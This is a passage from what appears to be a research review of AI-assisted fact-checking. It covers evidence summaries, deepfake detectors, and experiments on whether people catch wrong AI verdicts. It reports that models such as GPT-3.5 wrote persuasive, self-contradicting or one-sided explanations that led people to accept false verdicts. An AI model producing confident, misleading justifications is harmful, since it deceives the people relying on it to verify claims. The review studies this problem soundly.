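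They also concluded that what a model sees in a picture can override correct information in the text. GPT-4 gave the exact date for 7.6% of pictures from the text alone, but for 6.3% when it saw the picture as well. With the flood post, a model might read "November 2019" on the archive page and still give a later date because the bus looks newer. But the numbers don't show a general rule, because GPT-4's answers about location improved when it saw the picture, and the conclusion about location rests partly on comparing different models.

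Misread pictures were also a minor cause of error in a sample of GPT-4's answers, affecting 4.2% of them. Wrong answers based on irrelevant pages made up 17.9%, and another 10.2% wrongly said there wasn't enough information. GPT-4's content filter blocked 13.7%, mainly for pictures of conflict and violence, which fact-checkers often have to examine. Current models would probably extract dates much more reliably from the pages a search finds.

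### When a detector finds no manipulation

Some systems also run a deepfake detector, which looks for traces of editing or AI generation in the pixels. In *Fact or Fake?*, Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues measured what a detector adds to a fact-checking pipeline. In their system, a language model gathers evidence about the words and the picture, two models debate it, and a third decides. A second version adds the detector's label and confidence score to the evidence.

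The detector made the results worse on both test sets. The F-score fell from 0.81 to 0.74 on MMFakeBench, where most false claims involve misleading words or context, and from 0.55 to 0.51 on DGM4, which contains more edited faces. In one example, the detector gave an altered picture of Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, a probability of 1.000 of being real. A web search confirmed that she had taken questions in parliament, and the system accepted the claim. The text evidence was sound, but it was about the event and couldn't show whether the picture was authentic.

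A better detector might have caught that edit, but it would not help with the flood photograph, for which "not manipulated" is the correct result. Suppose that out of 100 posts, 40 are true, 30 use genuine pictures out of context and 30 use edited pictures. A perfect detector would clear 70 posts, of which 40, or 57%, are true. A cleared post is therefore more likely to be true than one picked at random from the original 100, but the detector cannot distinguish the true posts from the 30 that use genuine pictures out of context.

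Sagar and colleagues argue that detectors mislead the pipeline in this way when a real picture has a false caption. But their detailed examples of failure involve edited pictures that the detector missed, so it isn't clear how much of the lost accuracy comes from each problem. A false caption could also mislead a person if a summary of the flood evidence began with "The photograph is authentic". It would be safer to write that the photograph shows no signs of editing but that a copy appeared in November 2019. Rothermel and colleagues' separate scores for authenticity and context serve the same purpose.

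### Putting the pictures beside the summary

A summary can include the pictures it describes. For the flood post, it could show the posted photograph next to the archive's copy, with the newspaper's name, the date and a link to the page. The verifier could then check the match without relying on the system's description, and would be much less likely to miss "November 2019" there than in a paragraph about rainfall and road closures.

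The display would have to state how the two pictures are related, because "same photograph, published in November 2019" and "different photograph of the same street" lead to opposite conclusions. Without that label, a hurried reader could make DEFAME's mistake and accept a genuine photograph of Market Street from this morning as support for the post.

Adding a picture as illustration is unlikely to help. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* cites a 2025 psychology study by Whitehead and colleagues, which found that corrections of misinformation were no more effective when they came with pictures that proved nothing. The archive's copy is different because the reader can use it to check the claim. A stock photograph of a flood would not show when the bus picture was taken.

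## Do people judge claims as well from summaries as from full documents?

In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave one group of crowd workers full web pages as evidence and another group machine-written summaries of the same pages. Neither group saw a machine's verdict, so the experiment isolates the effect of the summaries.

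### Full web pages against summaries

The researchers took 120 statements from PolitiFact, 20 from each of its six ratings: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire, the label for the most blatant falsehoods. They used Bing to collect at least ten web pages for each statement. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, summarised each page separately in five or more points related to the statement. The researchers also instructed it to give responses that were "positive in nature", which could soften the summary of a page that flatly contradicts a claim.

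Each group had 100 US workers. Each worker judged six statements, which gave 600 judgements per group and five per statement. Each worker also judged two obvious statements that served as attention checks. Workers first saw a list of page titles and short excerpts, as in a search engine. Clicking a title opened the full page for one group and its summary for the other.

| Result | Full pages | Summaries |
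|---|---|---|
| Judgements at exactly the right level | 187 of 600 | 185 of 600 |
| Judgements in the right half of the scale | 418 of 600 | 420 of 600 |
| Average error, in levels | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| Average squared error | 3.06 | 3.27 |
| Statements on which the most common answer was right | 51 of 120 | 46 of 120 |
| Average time per judgement | 142 seconds | 123 seconds |

The workers' accuracy was therefore 31% in both groups, compared with 17% for random guessing among six levels. More encouragingly, about 70% of the judgements fell on the correct side of the line between Half True and Mostly False (second row, calculated by adding up the published counts).

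But many of the errors were large. Workers rated False and Pants on Fire statements as True or Mostly True in 44 of 200 judgements with full pages and 45 of 200 with summaries. Squared error gives such mistakes extra weight. Answering "Half True" every time would give an average squared error of 3.17, and neither group did clearly better by this measure.

### How much quality could summaries cost?

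Roitero and colleagues conclude that summaries preserve the information workers need, but their results are also compatible with some loss. They estimate that the average error with summaries could be anywhere from 0.17 levels larger to 0.11 levels smaller than with full pages. For accuracy, a rough calculation that treats all the judgements as independent gives a margin of about five percentage points in either direction. A five-point drop would mean 50 more wrong labels in every thousand, which would matter to a platform that relied on crowd workers.

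The nearly identical totals also hide differences that cancel out. Workers correctly labelled Pants on Fire statements in 26 of 100 judgements with summaries, compared with 14 with full pages, but they correctly labelled Mostly True statements in only 40, compared with 51. With summaries, they also called True statements False or Pants on Fire in 15 of 100 judgements, compared with 5 with full pages. With this many comparisons, a few differences of that size could arise by chance. A larger experiment would show whether summaries make people more likely to reject true claims.

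The time saving is better established, though small. In Roitero and colleagues' results, workers with summaries completed about 15% more judgements in the same time, which matches the times in the table (142/123 = 1.15). In their conclusion, they write that the number "nearly double[d]", but doubling it would have required an average of 71 seconds per judgement. At the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, the saving is about $23 for 600 judgements.

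### Most workers opened one link

Omitting a fact from a summary can do harm only if the person would have found it in the full document. Few workers in this experiment read enough to find such facts. In both groups, they opened just one link in about 85% of cases, although each statement came with links to at least ten pages. They almost always chose the first link, and they spent about two minutes on the whole task, including the rating and two further questions about the evidence.

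Some invented numbers show how easily the experiment could miss an omission. Suppose the first page contains the decisive fact for half of the statements, and a worker who skims the full page notices it half the time. If the summaries drop this fact from one page in five, the omission affects only

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05

or 5% of judgements, about the same as the margin of error. And workers may notice the facts that remain more easily in a short text, which would offset some of the loss.

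Roitero and colleagues didn't count how many summaries left out or distorted something important. They also didn't look separately at cases where the summary was wrong, unlike experiments on AI explanations such as *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). They had no group without evidence, so it isn't clear how much either the pages or the summaries helped. Workers said they had considered the evidence only slightly or not at all in 62 judgements with full pages and 92 with summaries. The titles and excerpts, which both groups saw, may have been enough for some workers.

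The experiment also tested summaries of single pages, whereas many fact-checking systems, such as VILLAIN, condense many documents together. In the flood example, a worker who opened only the weather bulletin, in full or as a summary, would never learn about the archive page. That worker could learn about the 2019 photograph from a combined summary, but if the summary left out the date, everyone who relied on it would miss the date. For people who open only one text, a combined summary could therefore be more helpful or more harmful than the summaries in this experiment. A better model than Llama-3-8B would probably make fewer omissions, but it wouldn't make people open more links.

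### Higher agreement is not higher accuracy

Workers with summaries agreed with each other more, both overall and at every level except Pants on Fire. Roitero and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They suggest that the shorter text focuses workers' attention and leaves less room for different interpretations.

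Agreement among workers is a useful sign of quality when they make mistakes independently. Suppose five workers read the full archive page for the flood photograph, each has a 70% chance of noticing the date, and noticing it leads to the right verdict. The majority will be right about 84% of the time, because at least three workers must miss the date for the majority to be wrong. If all five instead read the same summary, which has a 70% chance of including the date, they will always agree, but they will be right only 70% of the time, no more often than one worker alone.

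The results weakly support this. Taking the most common of the five answers raised accuracy from 31% to 42% with full pages, but only to 38% with summaries. Accuracy was also higher with full pages when the researchers used the median or mean. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the largest is five statements out of 120. Still, anyone who pays for several judgements per claim should not assume that the higher agreement is a benefit. One precaution would be to give workers summaries from different models, or give some of them the full pages.

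### Reading a brief before searching

An earlier experiment found a clearer benefit. In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020) let everyone search the web and gave some people a short text, called a brief, to read first. The brief supplemented the other evidence rather than replacing it.

The researchers tried several formats. A passage brief was a single relevant extract from Wikipedia, and an entity brief contained the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia page for each person or thing in the claim. A question-and-answer brief consisted of about three questions about the claim, each answered from a web page. For the claim that Social Security, the US pension system, was basically invented at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the passage brief described the early debate about how to fund the programme, which is relevant but doesn't settle the claim. The question-and-answer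 brief included the question of who invented Social Security and an answer naming people from that university who had developed the 1934 proposal.

Crowd workers labelled 500 claims as true, false or somewhere in between. Compared with searching alone, question-and-answer briefs raised their accuracy by 10% and cut the average time from 8.8 minutes to around 7. Passage briefs didn't improve accuracy. Graduate students who volunteered for a smaller test with 100 claims gained less accuracy, 4%, and checked claims about 20% faster. They had less room to improve, since they spent about twice as long on each claim as the crowd workers and were more accurate to begin with.

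Briefs written by people helped more than those written by BART, the early language model that Fan and colleagues trained for the task. A current model would write much better answers than BART. However, the human writers had read the published fact-check before writing their questions, so they already knew which questions mattered. No system has that advantage with a new claim. For the flood post, a writer with that advantage would have known to ask when the photograph first appeared.

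The briefs also discouraged further checking. About 45% of the crowd workers who received a human-written brief reached a verdict without using the search bar, and they were less accurate than those who searched. Fan and colleagues see this as overconfidence. Careless workers may also have been more likely to skip the search, so the brief may not have caused all of the drop in accuracy.

One of the human-written briefs shows why a search can still be necessary. The claim was that higher courts overturn close to 80% of the decisions they review from the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court. According to the brief, the median for all such courts was around 70%, while the rate for the Ninth Circuit was 2.50 cases per thousand. These figures clearly measure different things. The first is presumably a share of reviewed cases, and the second a share of all cases. A reader who took the second figure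 at face value would think 80% was far too high, although nothing in the brief refutes the claim.

### What journalists said about machine-written summaries

Fan and colleagues don't claim that briefs would help professional fact-checkers, who investigate alternative interpretations and have to publish an account of their work. In *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild* (2025), Altoe, Pinto and Pinto asked 103 journalists, 93% of whom had fact-checking experience, to assess a system for professionals.

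The system uses GPT-4o to write ten yes-or-no questions about a claim, five on the assumption that it is true and five on the assumption that it is false. It searches the web for each question, summarises the results, chooses one of PolitiFact's six labels, and writes an article and a shorter summary to justify the label. The journalists read a description of this process and then rated the system's material for five claims. For each claim, they also compared the system's summary with one by a human fact-checker.

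The journalists rated the machine's summary as more credible and rigorous than the human one in 60% of the comparisons, and as equally so in another 21%. In about 86% of ratings, they judged the summaries' coverage of the claim to be adequate or better. Most of the journalists (93%) considered the process at least adequately trustworthy, though some raised concerns in their comments about how the system chose its sources and dealt with bias.

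The journalists were less favourable about factual agreement, judging the machine's summary factually aligned with the human one in only 67% of ratings. If the figures cover the same comparisons, then in at least 14% of cases a journalist found the machine's summary at least as credible as the human one without judging that the two agreed factually.

The journalists didn't check any claims as part of the survey, with or without the system, so their answers can't show whether the summaries made them more accurate or faster. They also rated coverage by how well a summary dealt with every aspect of the claim, and the flood summary might score well on that even without "November 2019".

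Results on professionals' performance are less encouraging. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) cites an experiment in which written explanations from a disinformation detector helped laypeople identify false information but didn't help journalists. It also cites a test of an older tool, in which journalists judged that the tool had classified only 59% of claims correctly and that 58% of the evidence sentences it retrieved were relevant. The technology has improved a great deal since then, but journalists' high ratings of a summary still don't show that it improved their verdicts.

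### What fact-checkers require

Warren and colleagues interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents in June and July 2024. They asked how the interviewees work, which tools they use and what an automated system would have to tell them. The sample is too small to show how common each view is, but the answers show why a convincing summary may be of little use to a professional.

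The main requirement was that readers be able to repeat the check. Fact-checkers publish links, page numbers and the steps they took so that readers can follow them to the same conclusion. A Polish fact-checker avoids paid AI-detection tools because readers couldn't use them to test the result. An automated system would likewise need to report what it searched for, which sources it consulted and why it chose them.

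The interviewees also wanted primary sources, such as court documents, official statistics, or the person who made the claim. One avoided citing news articles because the media add their own interpretation. Automated systems rely heavily on news articles and Wikipedia, and a summary adds another layer of interpretation. For these fact-checkers, a summary is mainly useful for finding sources. An American journalist described opening every source a system lists to check that it supports what the AI attributes to it.

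A confidence score didn't help fact-checkers understand uncertainty in the way they needed. The director of one organisation asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another interviewee would have welcomed a score with a reason, for example that a key report came from a scientist with several retracted papers, but said that a bare percentage would make him more sceptical. Fact-checkers also need to know what information is missing so that they can ask an official or an academic for it. Three had abandoned claims because they lacked information, while another thought it was worth publishing that the evidence was inconclusive.

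A summary of the flood evidence that met these requirements might look like this:

> A reverse image search found the same photograph in the local newspaper's archive, dated November 2019 (link). It found no earlier copy and no photographer's name. The other three documents confirm last night's rain and today's road closures but do not mention the photograph.

This version is hardly longer than the faulty summary of the same documents. A fact-checker can see from it how the system found the decisive page and which documents are irrelevant to the photograph. It also suggests asking the newspaper who took the picture as a next step.

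Seven of the ten interviewees wanted to know where a tool came from, especially what data it was trained on. Some of them worked in languages or with accents that AI tools handled badly, and they wanted to predict when a tool would fail. Few wanted a technical account of how it worked. They disagreed about whether an explanation has to reflect what the model did. Some would accept a clear explanation they could pass on to readers even if it didn't describe the tool's inner workings, but the American journalist worried that a system might give a made-up account of its method. A list of searches and links avoids part of this problem, because anyone can repeat the searches and open the links.

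### How fact-checkers use AI tools

The interviewees used AI for narrow tasks, such as finding claims to check, estimating where a picture was taken, detecting AI-generated media and editing text. Several ran the same picture or video through more than one detector because they didn't trust any single result. Six described bad experiences using chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to find evidence, though one of them found ChatGPT useful for extracting information from long documents he had uploaded himself. He already knew the source and could look up the passage, so ChatGPT only had to locate the relevant text.

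Use of AI has grown since those interviews. In a survey of 141 organisations in February 2026, the International Fact-Checking Network found that 53.3% had made AI tools part of their work in 2025, and another 27.7% had tested some without adopting them. Only 5.1% used no AI, down from 20% a year earlier. The most common use was research and information gathering (77.4%), followed by translation (55.5%), while 30.7% used AI for writing or editing. Research could include anything from transcribing a speech to summarising evidence, so the survey doesn't show how many organisations rely on evidence summaries.

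Fact-checkers are using these tools more but have become more cautious about what they expect from them. The share who expected AI to take the lead in their work over the next three years fell from 12.9% to 5.8%, while 73% expected it to play a supporting role. Ethical or editorial concerns were the most common obstacle (54%), and 44.5% cited a lack of reliable tools. Half of the organisations had formal rules for using AI, up from 32%. These answers fit what interviewees told Warren and colleagues: they wanted help with slow tasks but intended to decide the verdict themselves.

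### Summaries of pictures

The experiments by Roitero and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues used text claims and summaries of text, so they can't show how well people judge image-text claims, or what happens when a summary describes a picture that the reader can't see. Altoe and colleagues' system also works with text alone. Claims such as "The photo shows..." were among those it most often misclassified, and the researchers recommend leaving them to systems that can process pictures. Chen and colleagues' summaries draw on pictures, but the researchers reported no experiment in which people used the summaries to judge claims.

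The result could well be different with pictures. A crowd worker who skims a long web page may well miss the decisive sentence, so only a quite poor summary would do worse. The same worker could compare two photographs within seconds, so replacing the archive's copy with a sentence would save little time and prevent the worker from checking the system's match. An experiment could test this by giving one group the two pictures with their dates and another group only the sentence, including some cases where the system had matched the wrong picture.

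## What happens when the AI is wrong, and does showing the evidence help?

The crowd workers in Roitero and colleagues' experiment saw no machine verdict, so they could not defer to one. Most fact-checking systems do give a verdict, and it is sometimes wrong. Whether people notice the error depends partly on what else the system shows them. Experiments with text have compared showing explanations alone, evidence alone, and both together, and their results differ on how easily a wrong verdict misleads people.

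### Explanations compared with passages

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 crowd workers to judge 20 claims each as true or false. The claims came from a dataset whose writers used Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other people. Half the claims were true, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

The researchers divided the workers into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw the ten top-ranked Wikipedia passages from a search, nearly 1,900 words in all. The third saw a short explanation, including a verdict, that GPT-3.5 had written from the same passages in the summer of 2023. The researchers used the last two groups to test possible remedies for wrong explanations. One group saw arguments for both sides, and the other saw the passages together with the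 explanation.

On average, people judged 59% of claims correctly without help, 73% with passages and 74% with explanations. Explanations took 1.01 minutes per claim, compared with 2.53 for passages. But GPT-3.5's verdict was right for only 78% of the claims, and the results were very different for the claims it got wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
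|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

The table splits every group's results by whether GPT-3.5's ordinary explanation gave the right verdict, including groups that never saw it. People who read a wrong explanation judged claims correctly only 35% of the time, worse than guessing at random and worse than the group that had no help. The figures in the last column are rough, since each comes from about 70 judgements by 16 people.

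Many participants wrote that a wrong explanation had looked convincing, particularly when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the subject and simply trusted it. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they probably didn't read the wrong ones more critically.

One of the paper's examples shows how a model can use an accurate source to make a false argument. GPT-3.5 was asked to argue against the true claim that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. It correctly reported that Voyager 2 had flown past in 1989 and that further missions had been proposed. It then treated the proposals as visits and concluded that more than one spacecraft had been there. It also gave the correct number of known moons, 14, but said this contradicted "more than 13". A verifier who checked these facts against Wikipedia would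 find them accurate, because the errors are in the conclusions.

People who caught a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself (41% of cases). For example, GPT-3.5 rejected a claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been taken to New York for burial, but its explanation then placed his death in Massachusetts and his grave in New York. Models from late 2026 probably contradict themselves far less often, so they would mislead people less often, but their remaining errors could be harder to spot.

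### Two attempts at a remedy

For the two-sided version, GPT-3.5 wrote one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false, and workers saw them side by side. This largely removed the over-reliance. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% when the ordinary explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% when it was right, because workers now had to choose between two arguments, and a language model can write a fluent argument for the wrong answer.

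One false claim, for instance, was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers with 2,326 wins. The argument against it correctly placed him fifth. The argument for it repeated that he was third and cited Wikipedia, which does not support that ranking. A reader without the source could not tell which ranking GPT-3.5 had invented. In 42% of the reasons they gave, workers had simply picked the side that seemed stronger. In another 27%, both arguments pointed to the same answer, sometimes because GPT-3.5 had failed to argue the side it was given. This agreement was a useful clue, but workers would lose it with a model that could argue any side convincingly.

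Two-sided arguments also can't make up for a failed search, since both draw on the same documents.

The other remedy was to show the passages beside the explanation, with citations linking the two. When the explanation was wrong, accuracy was 43%. This was higher than with the explanation alone, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance, and people who saw only the passages reached 54%. People also no longer saved time, taking 2.7 minutes per claim. They based 64% of their correct judgements on the passages when the explanation was wrong. Accuracy may have been low because people who had already read a verdict looked for support for it in the passages.

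Neither remedy reliably beat the passages alone, though combining passages with an explanation may be slightly better on average. GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time, and at that rate the figures in the table imply an overall accuracy of about 77% for passages with an explanation and 73% or 74% for passages alone. Confirming a difference of that size would take a larger experiment.

### How accurate does the system have to be?

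Whether explanations beat passages depends on how often the system is right. If that share is *p*, the average accuracy in Si and colleagues' experiment would be

with explanations: 0.87*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*)

with passages: 0.79*p* + 0.54(1 − *p*)

People are equally accurate with explanations and with passages when 0.08*p* = 0.19(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of claims the system gets right. This gives *p* = 0.19/0.27, or about 70%. Above that, people are more accurate on average with explanations. GPT-3.5 was only slightly above 70%, so the two groups had almost the same overall accuracy. If the system were right 95% of the time, people would be right 84% of the time with explanations and 78% with passages.

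The threshold is imprecise. With only 16 people in the group, the 35% figure could easily be off by 12 points in either direction, which alone would put the threshold anywhere from about 47% to 79%. A system's accuracy can also be above the threshold overall but below it for certain claims. When the retrieved passages lacked some of the necessary evidence, GPT-3.5 was right only 68% of the time, though people given the passages also did worse on those claims.

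A more accurate system makes fewer errors, but those errors are no easier to notice. In this calculation, raising accuracy from 78% to 95% cuts the number of wrong verdicts per hundred claims from 22 to 5, and the number of those that a reader accepts from about 14 to 3. The reader still accepts 65% of the wrong verdicts. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes testing, separately from accuracy, whether a system's justifications help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Its literature review cites several studies in which explanations made people more likely to agree with a model whether or not it was right.

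The 87% and 35% may also change as people gain experience with a system. People who have found it right in 95 cases out of 100 may stop reading its explanations critically, which would lower the 35%, while those who have published one of its mistakes may start checking everything. Si and colleagues' participants judged only 20 claims each, which gave them little time to develop either habit.

### Checking AI answers against an article

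Irons, Cooper and colleagues (March 2026), of the Australian research agency CSIRO, found a similar pattern in a larger experiment with a newer model. They asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. There were five answers per article, such as the study's location and main finding.

On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers produced the wrong answers by asking a model for plausible but incorrect ones. In one article, for example, scientists fed predators to keep them away from the nests of a large grouse species, and the share of nests lost to predators fell from 53% to 22%. The false answer was that predator sightings dropped by 70%.

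One group of 54 could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that BM25, a word-matching formula, ranked as most relevant to the answer. The last group saw only an explanation by GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model.

| Result | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
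| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers detected | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The last two rows are estimates from the two above them. Because 30% of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers detected is

½ + (overall accuracy − share accepted) / 0.6

For the explanation group, this is 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865)/0.6, or about 41%. Irons and colleagues confirm that this group detected significantly fewer errors than either other group.

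Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring only accuracy would have hidden the problem. People with explanations accepted nearly every answer, and accepting all of them without reading anything would have scored 70%. People with passages were more likely to reject right answers, and did so about one time in six.

By the same calculation as before, the break-even point between explanations and passages is about 74%, close to the 70% from Si and colleagues' results. Between explanations and the full article, it is about 82%. The two thresholds for passages are rough, but their similarity is encouraging because the experiments used different tasks and models.

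This experiment probably made explanations look worse than they would in a real system. The researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected to a wrong answer. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so people had good reason to mistake a one-sided argument for an independent check. Participants who saw explanations didn't trust them more than other groups trusted the passages or the article. They did place more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups.

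The study conditions also favored the passages. The article always contained the right answer, whereas a fact-checking system may never find the page that settles a claim. The researchers excluded people who rarely opened the material, so the results apply to people who look at the evidence.

Accuracy also depended on the type of answer. The groups were about equally accurate on short facts such as a location, but on lists and summaries, people given explanations were significantly less accurate than people given the full article. People given passages also scored lower than those given the article, though that difference could be due to chance. Although this analysis was exploratory, it suggests a risk for evidence summaries, which also combine several facts.

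### Evidence one click away

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found that people over-relied on the AI less when they could open the evidence in the same window. In the experiment, 208 crowd workers each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, and a percentage showing how certain the model was. Two buttons opened short extracts from the documents the model had used.

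The researchers chose the claims so that the model was wrong on four of the eight. For example, it accepted the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. Some participants saw the verdict and the percentage with no written explanation. A second group saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes how the uncertainty explanations work. The system first measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the labels "true", "false" and "not enough information":

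*u* = −Σ *P* log *P*

Here *P* is the probability of each label. If the model gives 98% to one label and 1% to each of the others, *u* is 0.11. If it gives each label a third, *u* reaches its maximum of 1.10. The system then finds phrases in the claim and the documents that agree or conflict, and the model generates an explanation of how each pair affects its certainty. For the flood post, the explanation might be that the news story fits the words "this morning" but the archive page conflicts with them.

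These explanations could be confusing. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. A source quoted this statement to reject it, but the explanation treated the quotation as support for the claim, and so as a reason to doubt the correct verdict, "false". One participant described some of the explanations as "very contradictory and confused".

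Participants used the model's prediction 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference. People used wrong predictions 32% of the time with uncertainty explanations, 39% with verdict explanations and 36% with no written explanation. But there could still be a real difference. A rough calculation that treats all judgements as independent suggests that verdict explanations could have reduced the use of wrong predictions by up to 4 percentage points or increased it by up to 12. All of these figures come from four claims, so one unusually persuasive error could have affected them considerably.

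The certainty percentage influenced people, who used 62.6% of the predictions with a certainty above 50% but only 46.5% of those below it. However, the researchers had chosen the claims so that half of the predictions in each category were wrong, so the percentage couldn't help people tell which predictions to trust.

### Who opens the evidence?

About 64% of participants in this experiment opened both extracts for every claim, and only three never opened any. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies, in which people followed links from AI answers to outside pages only 10% to 28% of the time.

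A written explanation reduced this checking. Without one, 83% of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 55% of those who saw uncertainty explanations and 57% of those who saw verdict explanations. Some people apparently used the explanation as a substitute for at least one of the documents. That saves time when the explanation is accurate. But if an explanation of the flood post left out "November 2019", people who skipped the archive page because of it could miss the date.

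Participants said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more often than any other information. In those cases they agreed with the model 50% of the time, compared with 64% when they hadn't used it. The evidence may have made them more critical, and some participants wrote that they spotted errors by comparing it with the explanation. But people who trusted the system less also consulted the evidence more, so some of them may have been inclined to reject its predictions anyway.

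Every group in the experiment could open the evidence, so the results can't show how much worse people would have done without it. They do suggest that a written explanation does limited harm when the evidence is easy to reach. Si and colleagues compared explanations with and without evidence, and found that adding evidence brought only a small improvement, which could be due to chance.

### Why the results differ

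People accepted about 65% of wrong verdicts in Si and colleagues' explanation group and about 59% of wrong answers in Irons and colleagues', but only 36% of wrong predictions in Warren and colleagues' experiment. Part of this gap comes from the choices participants were given. In Si and colleagues' experiment, anyone who rejected a verdict of "false" had to answer "true". Warren and colleagues let people choose between "use AI prediction" and "do more research", without requiring them to do the research. The 64% of wrong predictions that people declined to use therefore include cases where they were merely unsure. They also declined to use 27% of the correct predictions.

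The researchers chose this question after trying the experiment on a few people. They had first asked whether each claim was true or false, but participants often read the evidence and ignored the model. They changed the wording to draw attention back to the model's output. With the original question, people might have relied on the model even less.

The evidence was also much easier to use in Warren and colleagues' experiment, where participants had two short extracts beside the claim, than in Si and colleagues', where they had ten long passages to search. This may explain why showing evidence beside the explanation helped so little in the earlier experiment. Citations probably don't account for the difference on their own, since the explanations in both experiments pointed to specific evidence.

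Time limits probably mattered less. Warren and colleagues allowed five minutes per claim to create some urgency and discourage outside searches. Si and colleagues set no limit, but their participants needed only about two and a half minutes to use ten passages. Five minutes is therefore plenty of time for two short extracts, and far more than most people would spend looking at a social media post.

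Finally, Warren and colleagues hid the names of the sources and told participants to assume that all the evidence was reasonably reliable. Participants may have read more of the evidence as a result, since they could judge it only by its content, whereas someone who sees that an answer cites a well-known newspaper may accept it without opening the link. Several participants found it hard to trust documents without knowing where they came from, and some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source. The results may not hold when people can see the names, especially if the evidence comes from an unreliable site.

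For image-text claims, hiding the source would often make the evidence useless, because an old copy of a picture refutes a post only if the reader knows who published the copy and when.

### What remains untested for pictures

For text, the best-supported display shows a few short, relevant passages in the same window as the AI's answer. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who saw passages detected wrong answers about as well as people who saw the full article, and did so faster. None of the three experiments used pictures.

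The closest test with pictures involved only six students. *COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025) describes a system that first predicts a picture's true context, including its source, date, location and event, and then compares a caption with it. The test examined whether this predicted context would help people judge new captions for the same picture. The students first judged 90 captions for 30 pictures without help, knowing only that an earlier caption for each picture had been false. Three of them then saw COVE's predicted context for each picture. The other three saw an explanation of why the earlier caption was false, written by SNIFFER, the detector of mismatched captions.

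The accuracy of each group's majority vote rose from 34% to 86% with COVE's records and from 39% to 60% with SNIFFER's explanations. The records helped more because they covered details that the earlier caption hadn't mentioned. For example, an explanation that the flood photograph shows a different town wouldn't help with a new caption that gives the right town but the wrong year. The improvement is less dramatic than it looks, since 68 of the 90 captions were false and calling all of them false would have scored 76%. The students with COVE's records still beat that figure, and the records corrected mistakes without introducing new ones.

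But the students saw only pictures for which the system had correctly identified the earlier caption as false, so the test shows little about what happens when the system is wrong. COVE was often wrong on real posts, where its most accurate version labelled 58% of captions correctly and rejected two thirds of the accurate ones. The same model labelled 96% correctly when it received the true context instead of COVE's prediction, so most of the errors on real posts came from missing or incorrect details in COVE's records. A person who relied on those records could easily make the same errors.

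Showing evidence can also mislead people when the evidence is false. *Mitigating GenAI-Powered Evidence Pollution for Out-Of-Context Misinformation Detection* (2025) describes a test in which 20 people judged ten false image-text claims before and after reading AI-generated evidence. The false evidence led them to reverse 42% of their initially correct judgements. They recognised 74% of the AI-generated pictures but only 30% of the AI-generated texts. Image generators have improved since then, so people would probably recognise fewer of the pictures now. In the flood example, a fabricated news page with this week's date could persuade a careful reader who would have doubted an unsupported verdict.

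Other evaluations of image-text systems have mostly measured whether people find an explanation convincing. Li and colleagues told participants whether each news item was true or false, showed them the model's justification, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how thorough and convincing it was. A well-written justification for a wrong label could score highly on this test. Jaidka and colleagues cite an evaluation in which SNIFFER's explanations persuaded people to reclassify 87% of the false items they had first thought were real. This shows that correct explanations persuaded people, but incorrect ones may be equally persuasive. In their own experiment with ordinary readers, Jaidka and colleagues compared links, written explanations and a chatbot as ways to correct false captions, but they gave no group deliberately wrong verdicts.

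No experiment of this kind has tested a display that shows the two pictures side by side, each with its source and date. Such a display should make a wrongly matched picture easy to spot. But if the system found the right picture and copied the wrong date from the archive page, the matching pictures might make that date more convincing. The reader would have to open the archive page to catch the mistake.

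## Do people check better or worse once the AI is taken away?

In the experiments described so far, people judged claims with the AI's help in front of them. But people see many claims when they have no such help, for instance in private messages. Earlier use of an AI system may have taught them how to check these claims, or it may have left them out of practice.

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, separates two quantities that are easy to confuse. The tool-removal cost is the difference between people's accuracy with the tool and without it, after they have practised with it. The epistemic transfer effect compares groups at a later date:

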